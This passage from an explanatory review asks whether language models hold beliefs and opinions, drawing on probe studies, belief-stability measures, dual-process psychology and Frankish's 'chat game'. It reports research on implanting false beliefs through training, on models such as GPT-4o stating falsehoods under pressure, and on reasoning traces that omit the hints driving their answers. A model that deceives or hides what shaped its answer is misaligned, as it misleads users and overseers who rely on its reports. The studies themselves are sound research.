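The strictest internal test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 true claims along with 20 false ones, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which claims were implanted. The probe still identified most of the false ones. It missed those about events too recent for the model's original training, and three of the five about slightly earlier events. Slocum and colleagues warn that if a probe can distinguish an implanted claim from an ordinary truth, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves the claim. Their invented documents used more words expressing surprise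 than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that wording.

This experiment is the best evidence that weights can hold something that works like a standing belief. The trained model had no invented documents in its context when it wrote the oven software, yet the false temperature shaped what it did across new conversations. However, Slocum and colleagues tried to implant only isolated factual claims, not values or other normative beliefs.

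### Whether a belief survives alongside others

A belief can be strong when considered alone and still change easily. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) illustrates this with a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway". Its belief about Oslo is more fragile because it also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Every conversation puts different text in the context, so a fragile belief could produce varying answers even while the weights stay the same.

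To measure this, Dies and colleagues trained a probe to sort statements into true, false and neither. The "neither" examples concerned invented things, such as the city of Norminsk in the country of Jamoates, about which a model should have no belief. For each new statement, the probe gives a probability for each category. If "true" is the most probable, the model counts as believing the statement. If "false" is, it counts as disbelieving it, and if "neither" is, it counts as suspending judgement. The result depends on the probe's output, not on whether the statement is true, so a model can have false beliefs on this measure.

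The model's belief threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that count as beliefs. If a model had four beliefs, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.72 and 0.48, its threshold would be 0.48. The threshold can be lower than a half but not lower than a third, because the largest of three probabilities that add up to 1 is always at least a third.

The researchers then pair each belief, P, with every other statement, *x*, that the model does not disbelieve. They give the model the sentence "Given *x*, P" and use another probe to estimate how far it still supports P. The belief survives if this estimate is above the threshold, and its graded stability is the share of statements under which it survives:

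stability of P = (number of statements *x* under which P survives) / (number of statements *x* tested)

Suppose a model has 20 other statements it does not disbelieve. If its belief about Paris survives under 18 of them, that belief's stability is 18/20 = 0.9. If its belief about Oslo survives under only 12, that belief's stability is 0.6, even if the model initially supported both equally.

Dies and colleagues applied the measure to 12 open models released between February 2024 and March 2025. The sizes below are approximate, in billions of weights.

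| Family | Developer | Sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Google | 7, 9, 27 |
| Llama | Meta | 3, 8, 70 |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | 7, 12, 24 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | 7, 14, 72 |

The models' beliefs about city locations were the most stable. The researchers averaged the stability of each model's beliefs in each domain. The median of these averages across the 12 models was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. City locations had the highest median stability in 11 of the 12 models. Model size made no consistent difference to stability.

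The strength of a belief accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. The same statements also tended to be unusually stable or fragile across different models. This pattern could reflect how the facts relate to one another, but Dies and colleagues acknowledge that it could also come from the statements themselves or the shared method of measurement.

If stability is a real property of a belief, it should predict behaviour. The researchers paired beliefs with similar strength but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and then expressed doubt three times, for example by asking whether it was sure. They measured how much the probability of the original answer changed at each step, in either direction, and averaged the three changes. A probability that went from 0.95 to 0.90, then to 0.70, then to 0.75 would have an average change of (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.05)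 / 3 = 0.10.

The less stable belief moved more in 30 of the 36 settings, each of which paired one model with one domain. If stability and movement were unrelated, about 18 would be expected. But the effects were small, with medians between 0.01 and 0.03, and the 95 per cent confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 settings and entirely below zero in one. The general direction is fairly convincing, but knowing how stable a single belief is would not help much in predicting how much it will move in a given model.

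Dies and colleagues set out several other limits. A second way of estimating support moved nearly all the stability scores towards 1, so the ranking of beliefs is more meaningful than an individual score such as 0.88. The three domains consist of simple factual statements, and ordinary conversation is messier. High stability is not necessarily good, since a false belief that resists all evidence would score very well. They also treat the probe's probabilities as estimates of how strongly the model supports a statement, not as direct observations of its credences.

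### Consistent answers without pressure

Answers can vary because a model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested for this using only the models' outputs. They first gave the model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement. Then they asked about the same fact in neutral terms, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. They asked the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no matters, added two indirect questions. They counted the neutral answer as the model's belief if all these answers agreed, and recorded that the model had no belief if they conflicted.

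Many models made statements under pressure that contradicted their neutral answers. GPT-4o did so in about 45 per cent of the examples. In a separate check, the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been honest. Its reply matched their own verdict in 84 per cent of cases. So for these questions, models often had a stable answer even when their statements changed under pressure.

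Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, so by this standard they had more beliefs. Models trained with more computing power also had more accurate beliefs, though they were not more honest. Developers have since replaced these models, which date from 2025 or earlier, but the trend gives no reason to expect newer ones to be less consistent about facts. The trend doesn't cover opinions, because Ren and colleagues excluded questions whose answers are subjective or widely disputed.

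### Must internal evidence answer to behaviour?

Friedman and Duede think that researchers rely too much on probes and similar tools. They mainly object that a probe can't distinguish believing a claim from accepting it. Accepting a claim means using it as a basis for action, whether or not one believes it. An engineer deciding whether to close a bridge may accept that it can't carry ten tonnes, even though she would bet that it can. She stops relying on that assumption when less is at stake, whereas a belief responds to evidence and doesn't depend on what is convenient or safe to assume.

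A probe might well give the same reading in both cases, since an accepted claim also guides output, works across subjects and fits with other claims. Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem about fragmented beliefs, which guide a person in some situations and not in others. A woman might walk to a street every day without thinking, yet give a stranger the wrong directions to it. Finding out what she believes requires watching her in both situations.

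They also worry that the concepts researchers start with shape what they find. Some researchers trained a model on move sequences from the board game Othello, then used probes to look for a representation of the board. The results depended heavily on whether the researchers labelled the discs by colour or by whether they belonged to the player about to move.

Friedman and Duede propose that researchers begin with what language models do across many kinds of conversation, varying the instructions, prompts, available tools and earlier text. They draw on a debate in neuroscience about weakly electric fish, which adjust their electric fields when they meet. Researchers first studied this by applying signals to the whole fish. Only after watching the fish hunt did they realise that prey produce much narrower signals, and applying those revealed a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.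 Friedman and Duede accept that studying a model's internals can produce important results, but not that it provides the largest part of the explanation.

Goldstein and Levinstein, by contrast, think a model's internal states are better evidence of its beliefs than its behaviour is. Researchers have much less behaviour to go on with a language model than with a person, but they have complete access to its internal states. Behaviour is also ambiguous, and observing more of it may not resolve the ambiguity. A model that argues against rent control for a landlord may believe its argument or may be tailoring its answer to the landlord, and the text could be the same in either case.

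The best reply to Friedman and Duede is that researchers can use a probe in more than one situation. They can change the stakes or the evidence and record what happens inside the model as well as what it writes. They can also alter an internal state directly, which provides evidence that observation alone cannot.

Slocum and colleagues' results support both sides. A claim in a prompt behaved much like something the model merely accepted. The model relied on it in related tasks, and the ordinary probe classified it as true, but the model often dropped it when told to answer from common sense. Anyone using the ordinary probe alone would have mistaken this for belief, as Friedman and Duede fear. A stricter probe detected the difference, but it also flagged many claims from further training that had passed the behavioural tests. Whether that difference matters needs further work. Internal evidence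 needs behaviour to give it meaning, which is a reason to collect both rather than always give one priority.

### How far models meet the four conditions

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They trained probes on the main stream of activations running through a model's layers and on single attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Their conclusion is favourable overall, but the evidence is much stronger for some conditions than for others.

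Large models do well on **accuracy**. Mendozza and Søgaard found them strongly sensitive to truth, and Ying and colleagues' probes were nearly perfect on new examples of the kind they were trained on. These results apply only to settled questions, because accuracy can't be checked on others.

**Coherence** is moderate by Mendozza and Søgaard's measure. Dies and colleagues found much the same when they checked whether the probabilities for P, for *x* and for "Given *x*, P" were consistent with one another. At most 0.21 per cent of pairs passed exactly, though people's credences would surely fail an exact test too. The typical correction needed was small, about 1.5 percentage points for city locations and 5 to 6 for the other domains.

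The evidence on **uniformity** depends on how researchers train the probe. Mendozza and Søgaard, as well as Ying and colleagues, found that training on varied material produces a truth direction that works across subjects. A probe trained only on ordinary facts misses flattery.

The condition most open to doubt is **use**. Mendozza and Søgaard report that altering activity along their probes' directions reliably changes what models do. But in Ying and colleagues' experiment, the directions that improved answers were specific to a subject, and the general direction did not help. A single representation must meet all four conditions to count as a belief in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, so it isn't enough for one signal to be uniform and the model to use a different one. A model might instead track truth in several partly separate ways, and Herrmann and Levinstein allow that it would then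 still have beliefs in some sense.

For plain facts such as the capital of France, there is good evidence of a stored state that plays much of the role of a belief. There is far less evidence of one for opinions about rent control. The closest these studies come to opinions is Ying and colleagues' set of moral judgements, but those concern conduct that nearly everyone judges alike, such as telling a jury the truth. Researchers could apply the same probe to "Rent control is just", but without an agreed answer to check the result against, they could not easily tell whether the probe was detecting what the model treats as true, what most people think, or what developers have trained the model to favour.

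Researchers could still learn something by taking readings after the model has answered. Suppose the probe favours "just" before the first word and still favours it after the answer in the three conversations out of ten where sampling produced a "no". That would suggest that the model has a stable state and that those three replies departed from it. If the reading changed with the answer, the model would have no settled position, only a set of probabilities that is the same at the start of every conversation. None of these studies has tried this with a disputed policy.

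## Is a model's answer more like an intuition or a considered judgement?

A chatbot that starts its reply about rent control with "Yes" has taken a side before giving any arguments. If a person answered that fast, her friends might take it for a gut reaction. Many current models can write a reasoning trace before the final answer, which looks like considering the question first. Researchers often liken the immediate reply to what psychologists call System 1, which is fast and automatic, and the reply that follows a trace to System 2, which is slow and deliberate. This suggests another argument that models lack beliefs and views, which is that they only react and never make up their minds. How much that argument proves depends on what psychologists mean by the two systems and on whether a reaction can be a belief.

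### Two kinds of thinking

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, then *x* + (*x* + 1) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used this problem in a lecture and blamed System 1 for the wrong answer, according to Harvard Gazette's *Nobel Prize winner discusses judgment and intuition* (2008).

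In *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman explained that most of what people think and do is intuitive in this way. People also monitor their own thoughts and don't act on every impulse. But the monitoring is usually lax, so many intuitive judgements get through, including some that are wrong.

Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans had proposed an early version of the theory in 1975. Some evidence for it comes from a puzzle about four cards, which show A, D, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must decide which cards to turn over to test this rule: if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with some other number would break the rule. About one person in ten gets this right. Most choose A alone, or A and 3, the two cards named in the rule.

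People who made this mistake defended it by appealing to the logic of the task, and none reported simply picking the cards named in the rule. In a later experiment, Evans and Wason told different groups that different answers were correct and asked them to explain why. People tended to find reasons for whichever answer they were given, and were generally very confident in those reasons. The theory predicted this because, according to it, such explanations are rationalisations of a choice made by some other process.

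Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, distinguish the two kinds of thinking more precisely. Intuitive processes are autonomous, meaning they run whenever something triggers them. They use little working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they use it. Deliberate thinking relies heavily on working memory and involves "cognitive decoupling", the ability to reason about a supposition while keeping it separate from what one believes. A shopper does this when they suppose that the ball costs 10 cents, add up the prices and find that the total is wrong.

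On their account, people start with an intuitive answer, which they may then replace through deliberate reasoning. People are less likely to rethink an answer that feels right, even on tasks where that feeling is unrelated to accuracy.

Experiments on logical arguments support the distinction. In one set, 71 per cent of participants accepted an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Only 56 per cent accepted a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. In other experiments, people who had to answer quickly or hold something else in memory gave answers that followed logic less and believability more. If these demands had only made the task harder, people would probably have guessed at random more often.

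### Features that do not travel together

Older accounts described System 1 as fast, unconscious, automatic and prone to bias, and System 2 as slow, conscious, controlled and usually right. Keren and Schul, in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009), questioned whether two-system theories were coherent and whether the evidence supported them. One of their main objections was that the features listed for each system don't reliably occur together. An experienced nurse may correctly identify a dangerous infection at a glance. A man choosing a pension may compare the options consciously but carelessly, finish in a minute and choose badly.

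Two other critics, Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, point out that six pairs of opposite features can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but only two of those combinations would ever occur if the features always went together. Evans and Stanovich reply that no theory requires them to go together perfectly. They count autonomy, working memory and decoupling as defining features, and speed, consciousness and accuracy as features that often accompany them. They have also replaced the terms "System 1" and "System 2" with "Type 1" and "Type 2" processes, because the intuitive kind includes many separate mechanisms, from emotional responses to well-practised skills. Most writers on language models still use the older terms.

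*The dual-process turn* (2016) argues that the revised dual-process theory fails too, and *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich, finds their model of defaults and interventions similar to the single-process theory they oppose. Even if the revised theory is right, we can't infer from a language model's speed alone that its answers resemble human intuitions in other ways.

### The comparison, drawn in both directions

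Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, compare next-word prediction to System 1. The model produces each word in a single pass through its layers, with no chance to go back and test an alternative. But its own words join the context, which can then act as an external short-term memory, like a notepad for someone doing long division. Hagendorff and colleagues use this account to explain why some models fell for trick questions and why writing out steps helped.

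In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a guide for engineers, Roitman (2026) instead compares language models to deliberate thinking. Roitman calls them "quintessential System 2 machines" because they generate text one token at a time, can reason in steps, and do well on open-ended problems. The guide uses this comparison to argue that they are wasteful for simple decisions, such as whether an email is spam, where a specialised model can give a probability in one or a few passes.

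The disagreement is mostly about what to compare. Hagendorff and colleagues focus on how a model produces one word, and Roitman on how it produces a whole answer. Each description fits its subject, because producing one word is automatic and producing an answer is sequential. But producing words in sequence isn't enough for deliberation, since a child reciting a poem by heart does that without working anything out.

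### How successive models handled trick questions

Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 150 new problems modelled on the bat-and-ball problem. A third had the same structure with different items and prices. Another third resembled a puzzle about how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets, and the rest were about things that double every day. For example, if a colony of bats doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days, it half fills the cave on day 59, but the tempting answer is day 30. The researchers gave the problems to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and to several hundred people, each of whom answered a few.

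The earliest models mostly failed to understand the questions. GPT-1 answered the one about the bats with "a lot". As models grew, they began to give the tempting wrong answer, and the last version of GPT-3 in the study gave it more often than people did. ChatGPT mostly avoided that answer and, unlike the earlier models, usually wrote out its steps without being told to.

| Who answered, and how | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
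|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| The same model, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | about 95% | 0% | about 5% |
| ChatGPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% | 2% |

When GPT-3 wrote out its steps, it fell into the trap much less often, although it made many new mistakes because its algebra was poor. More surprisingly, when the researchers told ChatGPT-3.5 to give the shortest possible answer, it stopped writing out steps, but its share of correct answers did not change significantly. ChatGPT-4 still answered 88 per cent correctly.

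Hagendorff and colleagues note that if a person gave correct answers without showing any working, it would suggest a well-trained intuition. They showed that GPT-3 could acquire something similar from examples. It solved none of the bat-and-ball problems without examples, but about 78 per cent with 30 solved ones in its context. It didn't need to set up an equation, because subtracting the difference in price from the total and halving the result always gives the answer. ChatGPT may have seen enough similar puzzles in training to learn this short cut.

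That explanation is less convincing for the study's other test, which used questions with a false assumption, like the one about Moses and the Ark. One asked which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, though the church is in Barcelona. Such questions vary too much for a single shortcut to work on all of them. GPT-3 missed the error 72 per cent of the time, even though it had the knowledge to notice it. ChatGPT-4 caught 88 per cent of the errors without writing out steps, while people caught 26 per cent.

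These models are long out of date, and current models can solve the puzzles easily. The results still show that a correct answer to a trick question is poor evidence that a model or a person deliberated.

### What more reasoning changes

Many newer models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, so researchers can compare the same model with and without a reasoning trace. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, made this comparison with agents that operate a web browser. They used six models, a larger and a smaller one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Half the agents had reasoning turned off and half had it set to high.

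Each of the 3,600 agents shopped for a meal in a simulated online grocery store, choosing one of two products in each of six categories, such as bread and tomatoes, for a total of 21,600 choices. A third of the agents saw a neutral page, a third saw a page with one of the two products already selected, and a third saw a page that labelled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. The last two pages used nudges, features that steer people's choices without removing any option. The researchers varied which product they favoured, so an agent that ignored the nudge should have picked the favoured product half the time.

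| Page | Favoured product chosen, reasoning off | Favoured product chosen, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (target picked at random) | about 50% | about 50% |
| One product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| One product with the highest satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Both nudges, a preselected product and a customer satisfaction label, worked on every model. Reasoning weakened the effect of the preselected product and slightly strengthened that of the label. Halimeh and colleagues had predicted this from dual-process theory. A preselected option works on people who don't stop to think, whereas information about other customers works only if the shopper takes it in.

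Individual models differed widely around these averages. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48 per cent of the time, down from 84, so the nudge had stopped working on it. GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction label 99 per cent of the time, up from 91. Some Claude results were already at 100 per cent, so they could not rise.

The researchers conclude that reasoning redirects outside influence instead of removing it. That is a fair summary of the numbers, but one of the two nudges is more informative than the other. Customer satisfaction is some evidence of quality, and a careful shopper with nothing else to go on might well choose the better-rated bread. A pre-ticked box is much weaker evidence. So the results could also mean that reasoning makes the agents more responsive to relevant information.

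In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer intuitively or deliberately, instead of changing a setting. They assembled 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive answer and a deliberate one. For a question about whether a fasting diet is effective, the intuitive answer cited the healthy celebrities who follow it, and the deliberate answer discussed scientific evidence and individual health. The researchers made both kinds of answer about equally long, then trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to prefer one kind or the other.

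Models trained on the deliberate answers did better at arithmetic and symbol manipulation, and those trained on the intuitive answers did better at common-sense questions. The intuitive models also gave more definite answers, while the deliberate ones expressed more uncertainty. Accuracy changed steadily as the researchers shifted the training mix from all intuitive answers to all deliberate ones.

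Evans and Stanovich would probably call these differences in thinking style. In their theory, a person's style of deliberate thinking can vary by degrees, from careful to casual, but intuition and deliberation differ in kind. Ziabari and colleagues' results are also a reason not to treat a model's tone as evidence of deliberation. A developer can train a model to sound cautious about rent control, and the caution would not show that the model had weighed anything.

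### Speed, effort and awareness

The analogy is weakest on speed. A network does about the same amount of computation to produce "Paris" after a question about France as to produce "10" after the question about the ball, when the contexts are of similar length. A reply with a reasoning trace takes longer mainly because it contains more tokens. Speed isn't a defining feature of human intuition, so it can't show which kind of thinking a model's reply resembles.

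Effort is a closer match in one respect, because limiting the length of a model's trace can lower its accuracy on hard problems, much as a second task lowers a person's. Halimeh and colleagues confirmed this before their main experiment by asking the same six models to count letters in words. Accuracy rose from 80.3 per cent without reasoning to 99.3 per cent with high reasoning, mostly because the models improved on invented words, whose letter counts they couldn't have memorised. But people decide from moment to moment how hard to think, and they often stop early because thinking is tiring. A model's effort depends largely on its training and on a setting that someone else chooses, and there is no evidence that a long trace tires it.

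A model could meet Evans and Stanovich's definition of deliberate thinking, or System 2, without being conscious, just as it could meet several definitions of belief. Many people picture System 2 as conscious thought, but Evans and Stanovich regard consciousness as too poorly understood to use in defining intuitive or deliberate thinking. They also hold that both kinds have conscious and unconscious aspects.

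### The trace as working memory

The analogy is strongest for working memory, a defining feature of the distinction between intuition and considered judgement. Suppose a network has 80 layers. To produce one token, it can carry out at most 80 steps in sequence, one per layer, because information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A problem that needs more than 80 sequential steps can't be completed in a single pass. But each token the model writes becomes input to the first layer on the next pass. If it writes 200 tokens before answering, the longest possible chain of steps grows to about 80 × 200 = 16,000.

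In the bat-and-ball problem, a model might write that the ball costs *x*, then that the two prices add up to 2*x* + 1, then that 2*x* is 0.10. It can use each result in the next step because the result is now in the context. A person doing the sum in her head holds the same results in working memory. Without a trace or notes, it is harder for a model to carry forward a result it has not written down. The same difficulty arises when someone asks it to think of a secret number in a guessing game.

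Human working memory is small and fades quickly, whereas a model's context can hold a long document word for word. Working memory's small capacity explains much about human deliberation, including why it is slow and why a second task disrupts it. A model's reasoning trace serves the same function without that limit. ChatGPT-4's answers without written steps suggest that some reasoning also happens within a single forward pass.

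Decoupling is harder to assess. A model can write "suppose the ball costs 10 cents", derive a total of $1.20, and reject the supposition. This looks like a person reasoning hypothetically, but decoupling also requires the model to keep treating the supposition as a supposition. If a model supposed for the sake of argument that rent control reduces building, and three paragraphs later relied on this as an established fact, it would have failed to do so. None of these experiments tested for that failure. Such a test would be especially relevant to belief, because a system that reliably separates what it supposes from what it takes to be true must in some sense take things to be true.

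### Overriding a first answer

A model that replies without a reasoning trace can't take back its first word, though it can contradict it later, as Claude did when it began with iron and ended with cobalt. A trace lets the model try out an answer and replace it before the user receives a final one. Gemini 3.5 Flash seems to have done this when it rejected preselected groceries.

To override an answer well, a thinker has to recognise that it is wrong. Goldstein, Havin and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding Stumpers*, found that models at the time were oddly bad at this. They used 76 riddles that leave people stuck. One riddle was how Alex could be a blood relative of Bobbie, and Bobbie of Charlie, when Alex and Charlie are not blood relatives. (They could be Bobbie's parents.) GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 solved about 58 per cent of the riddles on average, and people solved 38 per cent. The researchers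 then showed people and models a correct and an incorrect solution and asked which was right. People who had solved a riddle always chose correctly, and those who hadn't did so 64 per cent of the time. Most of the models did worse than chance.

All four models in that study are obsolete, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. But reasoning at length doesn't guarantee that a model will abandon a bad answer. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, a model with a planted false belief considered the correct baking temperature in its reasoning trace but still gave the false one. Evans and Stanovich point out that people's deliberate reasoning can also be biased, as when someone searches only for arguments that support what she already thinks.

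### Does the trace show what produced the answer?

A reasoning trace works as memory only if its contents affect the answer. They did for GPT-3, whose answers changed when written steps were added. But removing the steps made no significant difference to how often ChatGPT-3.5 was right, so some of its written reasoning may have had no effect on its answers.

A model's written reasoning can also affect its answer while leaving out something else that affected it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning gave plausible reasons for the choice but systematically left out the pattern.

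Models trained to write long traces do somewhat better, but their traces still often leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39 per cent. Newer models may mention such influences more often, but a reader can't assume that a trace is complete.

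This resembles what Wason and Evans found with the cards, where people gave logical reasons for a choice that the wording of the rule had produced. If leaving influences out of a trace is evidence that models don't deliberate, then similar omissions are evidence that people don't either. But the omissions do limit what a trace can prove. Suppose a user mentions that he is a landlord, and the model writes a trace about housing supply and concludes that rent control is unjust. The trace alone can't show whether the model would have reached the same conclusion for a tenant. To find out, one has to change that detail and ask again.

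### Can an intuition be a belief?

The argument that a model merely reacts can now be set out as follows:

1. A model's answers are like the products of System 1.
2. The products of System 1 are not beliefs.
3. Therefore a model's answers do not express beliefs.

The first premise is fairly plausible for replies without a trace and much less plausible for replies with one. The second is false of people. *Maps of Bounded Rationality* describes Kahneman's research with Amos Tversky as a study of "intuitive beliefs and choices", and such beliefs are common. A woman who hears a key in the lock believes, without weighing the evidence, that her husband is home. She calls out to him and would be startled if a stranger walked in. Similarly, someone who answers "10 cents" and pays accordingly believes that the ball costs 10 cents, even if they gave it little thought.

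Intuitive answers also draw on beliefs people already have, so System 1 thinking is compatible with belief. The participants who accepted a bad argument about cigarettes did so because they believed its conclusion. When time pressure kept them from reasoning carefully, their prior beliefs influenced their answers more.

Schwitzgebel's dispositional theory and Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for belief don't require deliberation either. If a model answers "Paris" in a single pass and relies on that fact when planning a trip, the lack of a reasoning trace doesn't weaken the case that it holds a belief.

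Opinions are different, because an opinion is a position that a thinker has settled on. A sceptic could therefore replace the second premise with the narrower claim that nobody has an opinion on a question without having considered it at some point. This would explain why an instant "Yes" about rent control seems too slight to count as an opinion. But the claim is too strict for people, who take many of their political opinions from their parents and think them through only later, if ever. Perhaps an opinion requires only that its holder could consider the question and would reach the same answer if she did.

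On that weaker version, a reasoning trace is relevant evidence. In the earlier example, where the model's answer depended on which three of its five reasons came up, a trace long enough to include all five would produce a "yes" every time. If longer traces made a real model's answers more consistent in this way, and the answers stayed the same when the user turned out to be a landlord, we would have some basis for calling "yes" its considered answer. If longer traces still led to different answers because an early random draw steered the reasoning, the model would have considered the question in every conversation without settling it.

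Even if a model reaches the same answer every time, that might not be enough for it to have an opinion. Some philosophers hold that beliefs guide behaviour whether or not anyone has thought about them, while an opinion requires its holder to commit to it. A juror can find that the evidence points to guilt every time she weighs it all and still not have decided how to vote.

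## Does having an opinion require committing oneself to it?

The undecided juror has not yet committed herself to a verdict. If opinions in general require commitment, premise 3 of the popular argument, that a model stands by nothing it has produced, would count against models having opinions even if it didn't count against their having beliefs.

"Commitment" can mean several things. A person may settle a question and stop treating it as open. She may use her answer as a premise when she reasons and acts. Or she may be answerable for it, meaning that others are entitled to ask for her reasons and to criticise her if she has none.

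Settling a question, relying on the answer, and being answerable to others for it usually go together, but not always. A woman who privately decides to oppose the closure of her street has settled the question and may rely on her answer when choosing whom to vote for, but nobody can hold her to a decision she has kept to herself. A spokesman can be answerable for a claim he has never made up his mind about. A defence lawyer who builds her whole case on her client's innocence may still think him guilty.

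### Bets, sentences and premises

Some philosophers think that human belief has two levels and only the upper one involves commitment. Frankish traces the idea to Ronald de Sousa, who argued in 1971 that to assent to a proposition is to make a metaphorical bet on its truth. The bet is all or nothing, although the confidence behind it can vary. For example, a juror who has assented to "he did it" counts the defendant guilty throughout, even if her confidence drifts between 0.90 and 0.97 as she listens to the other jurors.

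Dennett called such states opinions and held that they are attitudes to sentences. He wrote that once people have a language, they have many sentences to sort into boxes labelled "True" and "False". In his example, a character in Chekhov's *Three Sisters* reads in a newspaper that Balzac was married in Berdichev, and repeats it aloud. Dennett never forgot the sentence and would have bet on it in a quiz, though without much conviction. People can hold such opinions with very little understanding. Frankish would offer "Quarks have half-integer spin" if someone asked him for a fact about quarks, but he could explain it only vaguely.

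Opinions like these may affect only what a person says. Acceptance is a more practical attitude, which the philosopher L. J. Cohen described as a policy of using a claim as a premise. An engineer can accept that a bridge is too weak, and treat it that way, although she would bet that it isn't. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Frankish's work gives the example of lawyers, who accept that their clients are innocent even when that is unbelievable.

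Frankish's *Mind and Supermind* combines these ideas. Basic beliefs are non-conscious, come in degrees, form without any decision and don't need language. His "superbeliefs" are conscious and all or nothing, and people can form them deliberately by committing to treat a claim as a premise. Suppose a man has accepted that he should avoid monosodium glutamate and that a certain brand of crackers contains it. He concludes that he should avoid the crackers and leaves them on the shelf. A superbelief is more than Cohen's acceptance, because the person must hold the claim with high confidence and use it generally, so the lawyer's premise doesn't qualify if she drops it when she leaves the courtroom.

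On this theory, the upper level depends on the lower one, because to have a superbelief is to have a basic belief that one has made a certain commitment. Frankish thinks that someone who sincerely says "I believe the crackers contain it" is making or renewing that commitment as well as reporting a fact about herself. Her words have authority because it is up to her whether she keeps the commitment.

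Critics doubt that belief divides neatly into these two levels. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that people can consciously feel their confidence in a claim fall when they hear evidence against it and rise again when they think of a rebuttal. People also ascribe all-or-nothing beliefs to one another without assuming those beliefs are conscious. The features of the two levels therefore seem to mix, much as critics say those of System 1 and System 2 do.

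All-or-nothing belief also has a well-known difficulty with long lists of claims. Suppose a historian accepts each of the 100 statements in her book with a confidence of 0.99, and that errors in them would be independent of one another. The probability that all 100 are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so she ought to think that the book probably contains a mistake, although she accepts every statement in it. According to the reviewer, Frankish holds that we have to live with this tension. The reviewer would prefer to keep a single, graded notion of belief. That may well be simpler, but it would still leave a difference between leaning towards a claim and adopting it as a premise, and this difference is what matters for a chatbot's opinions.

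### The chat game

Frankish thinks that language models have plenty of basic beliefs but don't use them to tell anyone anything. His argument relies on a distinction drawn by the philosopher J. L. Austin between saying some words and doing something in saying them. A person who says "Your hat is on fire" produces a sentence, and in doing so she also warns the man wearing the hat. Frankish asks whether a model ever does the second kind of thing:

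1. To interpret a system as acting for reasons, one must credit it with desires as well as beliefs, and they should be the desires it ought to have, given its needs.
2. People want to inform, advise and warn one another because they are living, social beings who depend on cooperation.
3. A language model has no needs that informing or warning anyone would meet.
4. There is therefore no reason to credit it with a desire to inform or warn anyone.
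5. A single desire, to play a certain game with words, is enough to make sense of its replies.
6. Therefore a language model makes moves in this game and does nothing else with its words.

Frankish calls this the chat game. It has one player, who receives text from an unknown source and must reply as a cooperative human speaker would, by being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. These are the standards the philosopher Paul Grice set out for conversation. Instructions can change the rules for one session, for instance by asking for fiction or verse. He compares the model to a chess computer. If we treat the computer as having any motive, the simplest is a desire to play chess, since it doesn't play for the thrill of competition or to pass the time.

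On this view, a chatbot never asserts, suggests, advises, warns or apologises. If it tells someone that their house is on fire, nobody has warned them, even if they are alarmed and leave.

Frankish sees a limited similarity between a model's beliefs and the idle opinions that Dennett described, since both guide only what is said and neither requires much understanding. He explains what models lack using Dennett's idea of a tower, in which the creatures on each floor have better ways of solving problems than those below. Creatures on the ground floor have only the responses that evolution gave them. Above them are creatures that learn by trial and error, then creatures that can predict an action's likely results before trying it, then creatures that learn from one another through language and culture. Frankish adds a penthouse for people who use language to commit themselves to premises and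 reason from them.

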